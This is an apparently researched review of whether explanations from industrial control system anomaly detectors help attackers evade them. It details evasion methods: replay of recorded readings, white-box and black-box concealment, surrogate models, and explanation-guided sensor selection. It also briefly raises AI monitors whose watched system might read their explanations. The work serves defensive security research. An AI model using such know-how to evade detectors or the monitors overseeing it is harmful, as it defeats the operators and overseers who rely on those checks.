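# Whether explanations from anomaly detectors in industrial control systems help attackers evade them

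## How learned detectors watch an industrial plant and what they report

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment, power generation or chemical production. Because a fault or break-in can damage equipment and injure people, researchers have built anomaly detectors, which are models that learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. An operator who receives only an alarm has to search dozens of instruments for the cause, so many newer detectors add an explanation, ranging from a ranked list of sensors to a short paragraph of prose. An explanation that helps an operator find a fault might also help an attacker evade the detector. Whether it does depends first on what the detector measures and how much of that it reports.

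### The plant and its readings

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a plant as a set of control loops. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level of a tank, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller uses the measurement and a target value to compute a command, which it sends to an actuator such as a valve, a switch or a motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats, taking anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. The controllers are often programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers close to the equipment. In plants spread over a wide area, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system supervises the controllers. It gathers the readings in a control centre, logs them, shows them on the operators' screens and handles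 alarms for the whole site.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) assumes a common arrangement in which the anomaly detector gets its data from the supervisory system. The detector has no sensors of its own, so it relies on the readings the PLCs report.

Detectors of this kind read process values: levels, flows, pressures and valve positions. Others read the traffic between machines. Kong and Youssef (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, gave a language model traffic in Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, and had it label the traffic normal or critical and record the evidence it cited. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, prepared recordings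 from one small water plant both as process values and as network traffic. The process version has one value for each of 51 sensors and actuators. The network version has nine entries, mostly the addresses of individual machines, each with eleven features such as the number of bytes sent or the variety of ports in use.

This difference matters a good deal for explanations. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, point out that physics and control logic tie process readings closely together, and that each reading belongs to a physical component. A detector that singles out one reading therefore identifies a place in the plant that someone can inspect. By contrast, a high value for port variety needs interpretation before anyone can act on it.

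### The test data

Attack data from working plants is scarce, and most experiments fall back on the same few public sources.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a real but scaled-down plant in Singapore. Goh, Adepu and colleagues, in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems*, describe six stages that produce five gallons of filtered water a minute. The dataset page from the research centre iTrust, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, describes a 2015 recording of 51 sensors and actuators over eleven days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and iTrust's own researchers carried out 41 attacks over the other four. The plant logs a sample every second, and *ShaTS* (2025), a paper on explaining anomaly detectors, reports a total of 946,722 samples. Fung and colleagues tested on 32 of the 41 attacks.

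WADI (Water Distribution) is a neighbouring testbed with reservoirs and consumer tanks. Its recordings cover 14 days of normal operation and two days containing 15 attacks. Erba and colleagues count 103 sensors and use 82, leaving out the stage that recycles water, while *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 123 variables. The testbed's operators have also issued an attack table with corrected dates, according to iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page, so two papers reporting results on WADI may not use the same data.

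BATADAL is a simulated water network made for a detection competition that ran from 2016 to 2017. Its data cover 43 variables, a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The original attack files contain some hand-made concealment, so Erba and colleagues regenerated them without it, with one reading every 15 minutes.

The Tennessee Eastman simulator models an anonymised chemical process. Fung and colleagues ran it for 40 simulated hours at a time, disturbed one sensor or actuator in each run, and produced 89 anomalies of controlled size. They note that these are statistical anomalies and do not necessarily match an attacker's goals.

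### From readings to an alarm

The most common learned design is reconstruction-based detection. Developers train a model only on data from normal operation because, as Erba and colleagues note, it is hard to collect examples of attacks without damaging the plant. Some use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the sensor readings and then reconstructs them. Others use a forecaster, which predicts the next set of readings from a window of earlier ones; the forecasters that Fung and colleagues trained look back over 50 time steps. Both kinds of model produce an expected value for every sensor. The difference between that value and the actual reading is called the reconstruction error, even when the model is a forecaster.

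Before any of this, developers usually put the readings on a common scale, so that a tank level in millimetres does not swamp a valve position that is only ever 0 or 1. The detector then squares each sensor's error and takes the average. With n sensors, where r is a reading and v the value that the model expected, the anomaly score is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - v_i)^2$$

and the detector treats the moment as anomalous if ε is greater than a threshold θ. Squaring makes one large error count for much more than several small ones.

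The threshold also comes from normal data. The detector that Erba and colleagues studied sets θ at the 99.5th percentile of the scores on its training data, so one normal moment in 200 scores above it, or about 430 a day at one reading per second. The detector filters out many of these by averaging ε over a recent window and raising an alarm only if the average exceeds θ, so a brief spike often won't trigger one. Erba and colleagues used a window of 60 seconds for WADI and three readings, or 45 minutes, for BATADAL. Fung and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile on normal data held back from training. Koistinen and colleagues look at sudden rises in the score instead of its level, and accept roughly one false alarm every three hours.

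These detectors depend on the plant continuing to behave as it did during training, and it may not. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took the errors of five detectors on SWaT, adjusted them for how much each normally varies, and set a threshold that would flag 1% of normal moments in the training data. In the test recording, that threshold flagged between 78% and 80% of normal moments for four of the detectors, but only 1.3% for the fifth, which derives an explicit model of the process. An alarm can simply mean that the plant's normal behaviour has changed since training, which is one more reason why operators want to know what caused it.

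### What the detector can report

Take a plant with five sensors and a threshold of 0.05. At some moment the errors, on the common scale, are as follows.

| Sensor | Error | Squared error | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4% |

The squared errors sum to 1.10 and average 0.22, well over the threshold, assuming they last long enough for smoothing to make no difference. The operator could receive six quite different kinds of report about this event.

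**The alarm** is a single yes or no. It tells the operator that the score is above 0.05 and nothing else.

**The score**, 0.22, also shows how large the departure is, here more than four times the threshold. It does not show which sensors are off, because five sensors that were each off by 0.47 would give the same score.

**The error per sensor** locates the anomaly, or at least begins to. The detector already computes these five errors and normally reports only their average, so reporting each one takes almost no extra computation. The operator can now see that sensor 4 stands out and the others are close to normal. If the error includes its sign, the operator can also use the actual reading on the screen to work out what value the model expected. This is the first output in the series that counts as an explanation, if an explanation is anything beyond the alarm and the score that shows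 why the alarm went off.

**An attribution** gives each input a share of the responsibility for the anomaly score. The crudest attribution is the last column of the table, and Fung and colleagues take ranking sensors by raw error from earlier work as their baseline. But an error in the model's output for one sensor may come from a different input. Suppose sensor 4 measures a tank level, which the model predicts partly from the inflow at sensor 2. If the flow meter at sensor 2 is faulty, the prediction for the level goes wrong and sensor 4 shows the big error. Attribution methods try to trace the score back through the model to its inputs, with mixed success.

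A **counterfactual explanation** gives a nearby input that would have led to a different decision. If sensor 4 had been off by 0.3 instead of 1.0, with the other errors unchanged, the average would have been 0.038 and there would have been no alarm. This provides an example of what the detector treats as normal, which even a perfect attribution does not. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022) states that such explanations can reveal where the model's boundary of normal behaviour lies. The arithmetic is harder in a real detector because changing one reading also shifts the model's expected values for the others, so software has to search for a suitable alternative.

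Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, found the usual counterfactual searches unhelpful for diagnosis because they adjust every signal a little, which makes the explanation unclear. Their method selects the sensors with persistently high errors and builds the counterfactual from those alone. They tested it on a small pump-and-tank rig with eight signals and on data from a truck with eleven. Der, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *PUPAE*, observe that engineers already describe an anomaly as normal data plus some particular corruption. In their example, an oil refinery must decide whether to send a hydraulic engineer or an intern with a new battery for the sensor.

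A written explanation can add how the components relate to one another and what probably went wrong, which requires knowing which sensor sits on which tank as well as the five numbers. Woo and colleagues describe a SWaT case in which a language model reported that a tank level was rising and unstable, compared this with normal behaviour for the current valve and pump positions, and named one valve and one pump as suspects. According to the attack log, the attackers had forced that valve open. Because this is a single case, it illustrates what such an explanation looks like but provides little evidence of how reliable it is.

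Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, restrict their language model more tightly. It receives a summary of the process rules that the readings have broken and must cite those rules by number. In their example, it reports a lasting mismatch between flow and tank level, and an actuator that does not match its reported state, as signs of a possible attack on the integrity of the process.

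Kampourakis and colleagues use hand-written rules rather than a learned model as their main detector, while Woo and colleagues learn a range of normal behaviour for each combination of actuator states. Neither system averages reconstruction errors as described above, though Woo and colleagues argue that their explaining layer could sit on top of other detectors. The systems also differ in how separate the explanation is from the decision. Kampourakis and colleagues run the language model after detection, and adding it left their results practically unchanged. In Woo and colleagues' design, the language model does not change clear verdicts, but it makes the decision when the evidence is ambiguous.

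The six outputs can't be strictly ranked by how much information they give. A counterfactual doesn't have to include the score, and a written explanation may repeat all of the other five outputs or hardly any of them, so two detectors that both "explain their alarms" can reveal very different amounts of information.

### Evasion, recall and the question

Evasion means altering what a detector receives so that it raises no alarm although something is wrong. Researchers mostly measure it through recall, the share of truly anomalous moments that the detector flags:

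$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{anomalous moments flagged}}{\text{anomalous moments flagged} + \text{anomalous moments missed}}$$

Successful evasion pushes a detector's recall towards zero, but recall is rarely near 100% to begin with. The detector that Erba and colleagues trained had a recall of 68% on WADI and 60% on BATADAL before any evasion attempt. In a comparison by Woo and colleagues, the graph-based detector GDN has a recall of 68% on SWaT and only 40% on WADI. A missed attack therefore doesn't prove evasion, which has to be judged by how far recall drops from the detector's ordinary level.

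High recall doesn't prove that a detector is good either. In the same comparison, an older method had 100% recall on WADI, but its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was 5.77%. Anomalies make up 5.78% of that test data, so the method did about as well as one that flags every moment.

Recall also depends on whether one counts anomalous moments or whole attacks. On BATADAL, the rule-based detector of Kampourakis and colleagues flagged 25% of the anomalous moments but caught 60% of the attacks, because they count an attack as caught if any alarm overlaps with it. An evasion method could remove many flagged moments and still leave most attacks detected at some point. An operator who needs only one alarm to start looking would then lose much less than the fall in moment-by-moment recall suggests.

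When an attacker who has seen a detector's explanations evades it, the explanations may not have helped. Attackers in published studies start with anything from full access to the detector's internals to almost no knowledge of it, and some would have succeeded without explanations. The relevant measure is therefore marginal leakage, which is how much better an attack does with the explanation than without it, all else held equal. In the five-sensor plant, the table contains more information than the alarm. Experiments are needed to determine whether the extra numbers would make evasion easier, and whether they would still do so for an attacker who already knows how the plant normally behaves. The same question arises for AI monitors, which are learned systems that watch another AI system's behaviour and flag what looks wrong. In that case, the system being watched might read the explanation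 itself.

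## What attackers are assumed to know, and how much it has helped them

How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can compute any explanation in advance and gains nothing by reading one, but an attacker who knows only how the plant behaves might learn something useful. Published evasion studies seldom give the attacker the explanations an operator would see, but several compare attackers who know a great deal about a detector with attackers who know very little. The difference in their results gives a rough idea of how much useful information explanations could leak.

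### The four parts of an attacker's knowledge

Erba and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts, following a scheme that Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli published in 2018:

- the training data, here the recording of normal operation from which the developers built the detector;
- the features, meaning the sensors and actuators whose values the detector receives;
- the algorithm, meaning the kind of model and its architecture;
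- the parameters, meaning the numerical weights that training produced, along with the alarm threshold.

An attacker can know each part exactly, approximately or not at all. A recording from a similar plant approximates the training data. A surrogate model, which the attacker builds to stand in for the detector, approximates the algorithm and parameters. Broadly, a white-box attacker knows all four parts exactly, a black-box attacker lacks the details of the algorithm and the parameters, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between.

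An explanation discloses only some of these parts. In the five-sensor plant described earlier, a report that sensor 4 has an error of 1.0 confirms that sensor 4 is one of the features. It also gives the error that the parameters produced for that sensor at one moment. It does not describe the architecture or include any training data.

### The same label for different attackers

Erba and colleagues divide the four parts into knowledge of the plant (the training data and features) and knowledge of the detector (the algorithm and parameters). They use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe only what the attacker knows about the detector. Their white-box attacker knows the exact model, its current internal values and the threshold, while their black-box attacker knows only that the detector is reconstruction-based. Either attacker may also have a full recording of the plant's normal operation,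 because someone who can alter readings on their way to the supervisory system can often listen to them too.

Attackers' assumed access to the plant varies separately from their assumed knowledge. The strongest attacker can read and alter every sensor. Others can read every sensor but alter only some, such as those that report to one controller. Others can read and alter only the sensors that report to one controller.

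Papers also differ on whether the attacker gets feedback from the detector. In research on image and malware classifiers, a black-box attacker can often submit trial inputs and watch how the classifier responds. Erba and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker in an industrial plant gets no such feedback, because a trial input that the detector flags may set off an alarm in the control room.

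In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker a little feedback. They used a rig that mixes liquids from two reservoirs in a third tank, with detectors that watch the network traffic. The attacker can delay messages between the controller and the equipment but cannot change their contents. At the grey-box level, the attacker knows which families of detector are in use and how such detectors usually prepare their data, and has recordings of normal operation from a related process. The attacker also receives, at most once a second, a noisy signal of whether the detector has raised an alert. This corresponds to the bare alarm, the least informative of the outputs described earlier. At the black-box level, the attacker has none of this information.

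Xaviar and Ardakanian use "grey-box" for an attacker with much better feedback. In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), they study GDN and a later extension, TopoGDN, which learn a graph linking each sensor to the sensors most similar to it. Their attacker knows this graph and can query the detector for its decisions, but doesn't have the detector's parameters or training data. They consider this realistic because an operator might disclose the graph for regulatory reasons, or an attacker might infer it from old readings. They also assume that black-box attackers in general can query the detector, whereas Erba and colleagues assume theirs cannot.

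*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) grades attackers by what they know about the plant, from the usual range of each reading up to the physics that relates the readings to each other. None of these attackers knows anything about the detector.

Detector designers have tended to assume strong attackers. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) reviewed nine earlier proposals for detectors. In many of them, the attacker could use a model of the physical system. One proposal assumed an attacker who also knew the statistical test and its thresholds, and another assumed an insider who knew both the process and the communications. These are cautious assumptions for testing a defence, but they don't show how much of that knowledge an attacker needs.

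Because the labels mean such different things, results from two papers can be compared only if their attackers had similar data, similar control over the sensors and similar feedback. Comparisons within one paper are safer.

### Two water systems in 2020

Erba and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker against an autoencoder that two of the researchers had published two years earlier. The recordings already contained physical manipulations, and the attackers tried to hide them by altering the readings that reached the detector.

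When attackers could alter every reading, recall on BATADAL fell from 60% to 14% for both the white-box and the black-box attacker. On WADI, it fell from 68% to 7% for the white-box attacker and 31% for the black-box attacker, so knowledge of the detector lowered recall by a further 24 percentage points.

Even the white-box attacker's 24-point advantage disappears if the black-box attacker uses a simpler method. A replay attack substitutes readings recorded earlier during normal operation and requires no knowledge of the detector. Replaying every sensor reduced the detector's recall to zero on BATADAL and to 7% on WADI, which beat the white-box attack on one dataset and equalled it on the other. This makes sense because the detector learned to accept normal operation, and a complete recording reproduces it.

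Few attackers would control every sensor, though. Erba and colleagues also tried an attacker who had taken over a single controller and could alter only the readings it reported. On BATADAL recall was then 34% for both kinds of attacker. On WADI it was 12% for the white-box attacker and 36% for the black-box attacker. Replay no longer closed this gap, since replaying one controller's sensors on WADI left recall at 64%. (The paper calls this an increase, although it is slightly below the ordinary 68%.)

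Partial replay often made attacks easier to detect. Even with a favourable choice of sensors on BATADAL, replay raised recall above its ordinary level unless it covered at least 40 of the 43 variables, because the mismatch between old and live readings was itself anomalous. But replaying one controller's sensors on BATADAL lowered recall to 36%, and replaying three or more well-chosen sensors on WADI also lowered it.

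Two further tests varied how much the black-box attacker knew about the plant. In the first, recall was 39% on BATADAL and 45% on WADI when the attacker could read only the captured controller's sensors, compared with 34% and 36% when the attacker could read the whole plant. The second test gave the attacker control of every sensor again but less recorded data. With 5% of the normal data, the attacker still brought recall on BATADAL down to 22%. For WADI, where 5% amounts to 16 hours, the paper gives two incompatible figures, 24% in the main text and 50% in an appendix. The first would mean that the attacker did better with less data, and the second that having less data made the attack much less effective.

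Knowledge of the plant also worked against detectors of other designs. Erba and colleagues tested the readings that their black-box attacker had produced for BATADAL on two detectors with different architectures, whose ordinary recall was 63% and 67%. Recall fell for both detectors. One was more vulnerable than the original autoencoder, and the other was about as vulnerable. All three models had learned to reproduce the same normal behaviour, so an attacker who could imitate that behaviour did not need to know which model was in use.

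Finally, they set up the autoencoder at the WADI testbed and repeated five manipulations while the plant was running. The detector caught four of the five without concealment but none when either a white-box or a black-box attacker concealed them. Five events are a small sample, and the attackers again controlled every sensor, but the result is consistent with those from recorded data.

### Less informed attackers and a detector that resisted

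The black-box attackers in those experiments still had to learn how the plant's readings relate to each other. Erba and Tippenhauer asked whether attackers needed to learn this. Their attacker could listen to normal traffic but knew neither the physics of the process nor the detector's thresholds, and prepared the false readings in advance. They tested four detectors from leading security conferences. Because earlier work had attacked deep-learning detectors, they chose designs based on data mining, statistics or other forms of machine learning.

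Three of the four detectors failed, and in some cases recall fell to zero, even against the crudest false readings. Erba and Tippenhauer attribute the fourth detector's resistance to what it checks. They distinguish several kinds of consistency: readings should agree with one another, each reading should change plausibly over time, and its average and noise should match those of the real sensor. A detector that checks only some of these can accept readings that no working plant would produce.

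They also observe that a person could have spotted many of these false readings. An attacker who defeats the detector may therefore still fail to deceive operators who are watching the screens.

Explanations could have given attackers little extra help against the three detectors that failed, since attackers who knew almost nothing about them had already succeeded. They could matter for the fourth detector if it kept attackers out only because they didn't know its internals. But the experiment treated every detector as a black box, so it does not show whether better-informed attackers would have evaded the fourth.

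### Where knowledge of the detector mattered more

The results of Pasikhani and colleagues look very different from those on the water systems. They tested five neural-network detectors, which had recalls of 84% to 99% against an attacker who delayed messages at random. Attackers who had learned when to act were much better at evading detection. The figures below are for the more cautious of these attackers' two strategies.

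| Attacker's knowledge | Recall across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Black-box | 69–70% |
| Grey-box | 28–37% |
| White-box | 0.1% or less |

Here the detectors caught the black-box attacker most of the time, but almost never caught the white-box attacker, who knew the detector. Retraining the detectors on examples of the attacks made little difference. Recall rose to between 5% and 7% against the white-box attacker and stayed at around 70% against the black-box attacker.

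However, recall understates the black-box attacker's success. Between 82% and almost 100% of the detectors' alarms were correct against random delays, but only about 51% were correct against the black-box attacker. Unless the mix of normal and attacked moments also changed between the two tests, the detectors had already lost much of their ability to tell the two apart. The black-box attacker may also have had more help than its definition suggests, because the attackers practised in a simulation that contained detectors before they faced new ones.

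One possible reason for the difference from the water systems is that these detectors worked on network traffic, especially its timing. A recording of tank levels and valve positions would not show an attacker what timing such a detector accepts. The paper is also unclear about how the detectors learned, describing them in one place as autoencoders and in another as classifiers trained on traffic labelled as normal or attack. Such a classifier's decisions depend partly on which attacks its developers included in the training data, and an attacker could not learn that by listening to the plant.

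In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) measured an outcome closer to what an attacker wants. Their data come from a hydraulic test rig with 17 measurement channels. Alongside the detector, a second model uses the same channels to judge the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump. The attacker tries to make a worn part look healthy without alerting the detector. Harm is the change in the second model's output, on a standardised scale.

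With white-box knowledge the median harm was 0.155. The researchers then repeated the attacks with surrogates in place of the real models. Surrogates with the same architecture, built from between 10% and 100% of the data or with independently trained weights, produced median harm of 0.058 to 0.156. The best of them did as well as the real thing, and the worst retained a little over a third of the harm. A surrogate with a different architecture produced 0.089. The attacks also left very little trace in the real detector's errors. (Chebolu and colleagues call this trace "leakage", which has nothing to do with disclosure.)

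An attacker with suitable data and the right architecture could therefore sometimes do without the parameters. All of these surrogates still represent partial knowledge, because the study excluded fully black-box attacks. A detector that catches nearly all random tampering can still be weak against someone who knows what it overlooks. When the study compared changes of matched size, the detector raised an alarm for about 96% of the random ones but only 37% of those designed to be least visible to it.

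Xaviar and Ardakanian come closest to testing whether an explanation helps an attacker. Their attacker could alter the readings of five sensors, but not those of the sensor whose alarm mattered. They compared several ways of choosing the five, including an explanation method that identifies the sensors that most influence a decision. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. A lower score means a more successful attack.

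| Detector and data | No attack | Random choice | Rule of thumb | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN on SWaT | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GDN on WADI | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| TopoGDN on SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN on WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The attacks in the last two columns chose sensors differently but altered the readings in the same way, so these are the columns to compare. The random attack differed from them in both respects. Choosing sensors by explanation helped in all four cases, only slightly for GDN on SWaT but a lot for TopoGDN. The explanation-based attack also used the sensors' positions in the graph to choose them, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

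In this study, however, the attacker built a surrogate model from the detector's answers and explained the surrogate's decisions, rather than using leaked explanations from an operator. The results show that knowing which sensors influence a decision can help an attacker evade detection, and that an attacker with enough query access can learn which sensors these are without seeing any of the operator's explanations.

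### The gap as a rough limit on leakage

These results suggest a way to estimate how much an explanation could help an attacker before anyone has tested it. Suppose two attackers have the same access to the plant, but one knows nothing about the detector's internals and the other knows everything about them. Let R_black and R_white be the detector's recall under their respective best attacks. Let R_expl be its recall under the best attack by a third attacker, who is like the first but also reads explanations.

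The third attacker can always ignore the explanations, and so should do no worse than the first. The white-box attacker can compute every explanation the detector could give, and so should do no worse than the third. Lower recall is better for the attacker, which gives

$$R_{\text{white}} \le R_{\text{expl}} \le R_{\text{black}}$$

and therefore

$$R_{\text{black}} - R_{\text{expl}} \le R_{\text{black}} - R_{\text{white}}.$$

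The left side of the second line is the marginal leakage, measured in recall, and the right side is the gap between black-box and white-box results. If the gap is small, an explanation can't add much, but if it is large, an explanation might add a lot or nothing, depending on what it contains.

The table applies this to the studies that report recall at both levels. It uses the best black-box result in each case, including replay.

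| Setting | Ordinary recall | Black-box | White-box | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues, BATADAL, all sensors | 60% | 0% | 14% | −14 |
| The same, one controller | 60% | 34% | 34% | 0 |
| Erba and colleagues, WADI, all sensors | 68% | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| The same, one controller | 68% | 36% | 12% | 24 |
| Pasikhani and colleagues, cautious strategy | 84–99% | 69–70% | 0.1% or less | about 70 |

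The gap in the first row is negative, which should be impossible because the white-box attacker could have used replay too. The inequalities hold for the best possible attacks, but researchers can only measure the attacks they try, so the measured gap is a rough indication and not a strict bound. Erba and colleagues say their attacks are "not necessarily optimal", and their white-box attack stopped searching after a limited number of attempts. A better white-box attack might reveal a gap where the table shows zero for one controller on BATADAL, and a better black-box attack might shrink the 24-point gap on WADI.

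The comparison should also start from an attacker who sees the alarm but not the explanation. In the study by Pasikhani and colleagues, the grey-box attacker is closer to this description than the black-box attacker. Measured from the grey-box level, the room for improvement shrinks from about 70 points to between 28 and 37. But the grey-box attacker also had recordings and general knowledge of the detectors, and the experiment did not isolate how much the alarm alone contributed.

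The inequalities assume that both attackers know the same things about the plant and that the explanation discloses only facts about the detector. A written explanation might also describe a tank or valve that the attacker cannot observe, and the argument would not cover it. The tests with one controller give some idea of how much this could help. When the black-box attacker could read only that controller's sensors, the gap to the white-box attacker was 5 points on BATADAL and 33 on WADI, instead of 0 and 24. The attacker with the poorest view of the plant had the most to gain, although this comparison mixes knowledge of the plant with knowledge of the detector.

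Recall is also an incomplete measure of success. In the mixing rig, the cautious strategy shifted the process about 3% from its targets, while a more aggressive strategy shifted it 9% but was easier to detect at the grey-box level. An attacker with better information might use it to cause more damage at the same risk of detection, and a gap in recall would not show this. Chebolu and colleagues measured harm, which would show it, but they have no black-box result to compare against.

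Subject to these reservations, the measured results indicate that an explanation could give almost no further help to an attacker who controls the whole plant and faces a reconstruction-based detector. It could help more when the attacker controls only part of the plant, or when the detector relies on something that recordings of the process do not show.

### Whether the figures carry over to a real plant

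All of these figures come from simulators and test rigs. Blakely compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels. Blakely applied disturbances to both processes, built by the same rules and scaled to each process's normal behavior. Every detector was set to flag no more than 0.1% of normal moments, or at most about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds.

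On the simulator, the better of the two neural-network detectors flagged around 90% or more of the disturbed moments for two of the seven disturbances. On the real loop, its best result on any of the nine disturbances was 12%. Classical statistical methods held up much better. At least one of them flagged every disturbed moment in six of the seven cases on the simulator and seven of the nine on the loop. But they fell from 100% to 6% on one disturbance, an artificial oscillation in the flow readings.

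The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator to the loop better than their detection rates did. Detectors that did well on the simulator tended to do well on the loop, though Blakely calls this association positive and does not say it is statistically significant. The two plants run different processes, so the difference in detection rates cannot be attributed to simulation alone.

Blakely's disturbances were not adapted to any detector, so the study does not measure how much knowing the detector helps an attacker. It does affect how to interpret the gaps, however. If a detector flags only 12% of disturbed moments, a leak can lower its recall by at most 12 points. A gap of 24 or 70 points on a test rig might be much smaller on a real plant because the detector's recall was lower to begin with.

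No family of detectors caught replay on either process, but this was an easier test than the one on the water systems. Blakely altered recordings of normal operation, so the replayed readings hid no physical manipulation and had less to contradict. The result is therefore weaker support than it seems for the finding that an attacker with old recordings needs no knowledge of the detector.

### Any input, or one past event

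The white-box attacker studied by Erba and colleagues could also submit any set of readings to a copy of the detector and receive the reconstruction error for each sensor. An operator might see these same errors as an explanation, but the attacker could request them as often as its computing resources allowed, for readings that had never occurred, and without setting off an alarm.

The explanation an operator receives covers one past event. It gives the errors for the readings at that moment, but not how those errors would change if the readings were different. A counterfactual explanation adds one alternative, but the software chooses which one. Even a long archive of explanations would cover only events that raised alarms, and would reveal little about the many combinations of readings that did not.

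The 24 points on WADI therefore reflect how much an attacker gained from having both unlimited explanations for inputs of their choice and the exact threshold. A few explanations of past events should help less, but none of these studies measured how much less.

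## What the explanations contain and how accurate they are

How much an attacker could learn from the explanation of a past alarm depends on what the explanation contains and whether it is correct. An explanation can be correct in two easily confused ways. It has diagnostic accuracy if it names the component that caused the incident, and it is faithful if it accurately describes how the detector reached its output. Operators need diagnostic accuracy to find the fault. Faithfulness affects what an attacker can learn, because an explanation that misdescribes the detector gives little reliable information about it. Published tests on industrial data mostly measure diagnostic accuracy, and the results are worse than early work suggested.

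### Four ways to compute an explanation

The simplest explanation ranks sensors and actuators by their squared reconstruction error. This ranking needs no further access to the model and no approximation. However, the largest error may not be at the component that caused it, as with the faulty flow meter described earlier.

Other methods trace the output back to the inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the readings, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results:

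$$f(x) \approx b + \sum_{j} w_j x_j$$

Here f is the model's output, x_j is the reading from component j, and the weights w_j are the explanation. LIME queries the model many times but doesn't need its parameters. The formula holds only close to the original readings, and a different random set of copies gives slightly different weights. LEMNA, a method designed for security applications, works similarly but fits a more flexible local model.

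SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff fairly among players who cooperate. The players here are the n components. For any set S of components, let v(S) be the model's output when those components keep their actual readings and the rest take readings from a background sample of the training data. The share for component j is

$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

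which is the average change in output when j joins the set, over all the orders in which the components could join. Suppose a plant has two sensors, and the anomaly score is 0.02 with background readings for both, 0.10 with only sensor A's actual reading, 0.04 with only sensor B's, and 0.22 with both. Sensor A adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.18 if it joins second, so its share is 0.13. Sensor B adds 0.02 or 0.12, so its share is 0.07. The shares sum to 0.20, the whole rise in the score. SHAP needs queries and background data but no parameters. With 44 components, an exact calculation would cover about nine trillion sets for each component, so in practice software samples a small fraction of them.

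Gradient methods do need the parameters. The basic version, called a saliency map, calculates how fast the anomaly score ε would change if reading r_j changed slightly, and multiplies this by the reading:

$$A_j = r_j \, \frac{\partial \varepsilon}{\partial r_j}$$

A gradient-based explanation gives one number per component for each moment in the input window. Variants average these numbers over noisy copies of the readings or along a path from a normal reference state to the actual readings.

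LIME, SHAP and LEMNA require a model with one output, but a plant detector predicts a value for every component. Fung and colleagues followed earlier practice and applied them to the prediction with the largest error. The resulting explanations therefore cover only that prediction, while a saliency map covers the whole anomaly score.

These requirements apply to whoever computes the explanation. An operator's software needs the parameters to produce a saliency map, but someone reading the map sees only numbers derived from those parameters.

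### Tests on 156 manipulations

Fung and colleagues tested explanations on many more attacks than earlier evaluations, one of which covered ten attacks and another two. They built five detectors, two of them statistical. AR predicts each component's next value from its own last ten values, and PASAD measures how far each component's recent signal has moved from its normal pattern. The other three, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and two kinds of recurrent neural network (GRU and LSTM), predict the state of the whole plant.

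Besides ranking by raw error, they tried eight attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency maps and three variants of them, and a method that replaces one component's readings with their normal average and measures the change in the score. They call this method counterfactual, although it returns a share for each component rather than an alternative input.

Some of the real attacks on SWaT and WADI altered several components at once. The researchers scored each alteration separately, which gave 67 manipulations, and added their 89 simulated anomalies.

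AvgRank sorts the components by attribution, divides the manipulated component's position by the number of components, and averages the result over all anomalies. Lower scores are better. On a plant with 51 components, a score of 0.2 means the manipulated component ranks about tenth on average, while random ordering would score about 0.5. The table shows the results of ranking by raw error at the moment of detection.

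| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right component first | In the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

In the earlier study, a few of the largest errors were enough to locate eight of ten attacks. In this study, the largest error pointed to the right component less than 40% of the time, even with the best detector.

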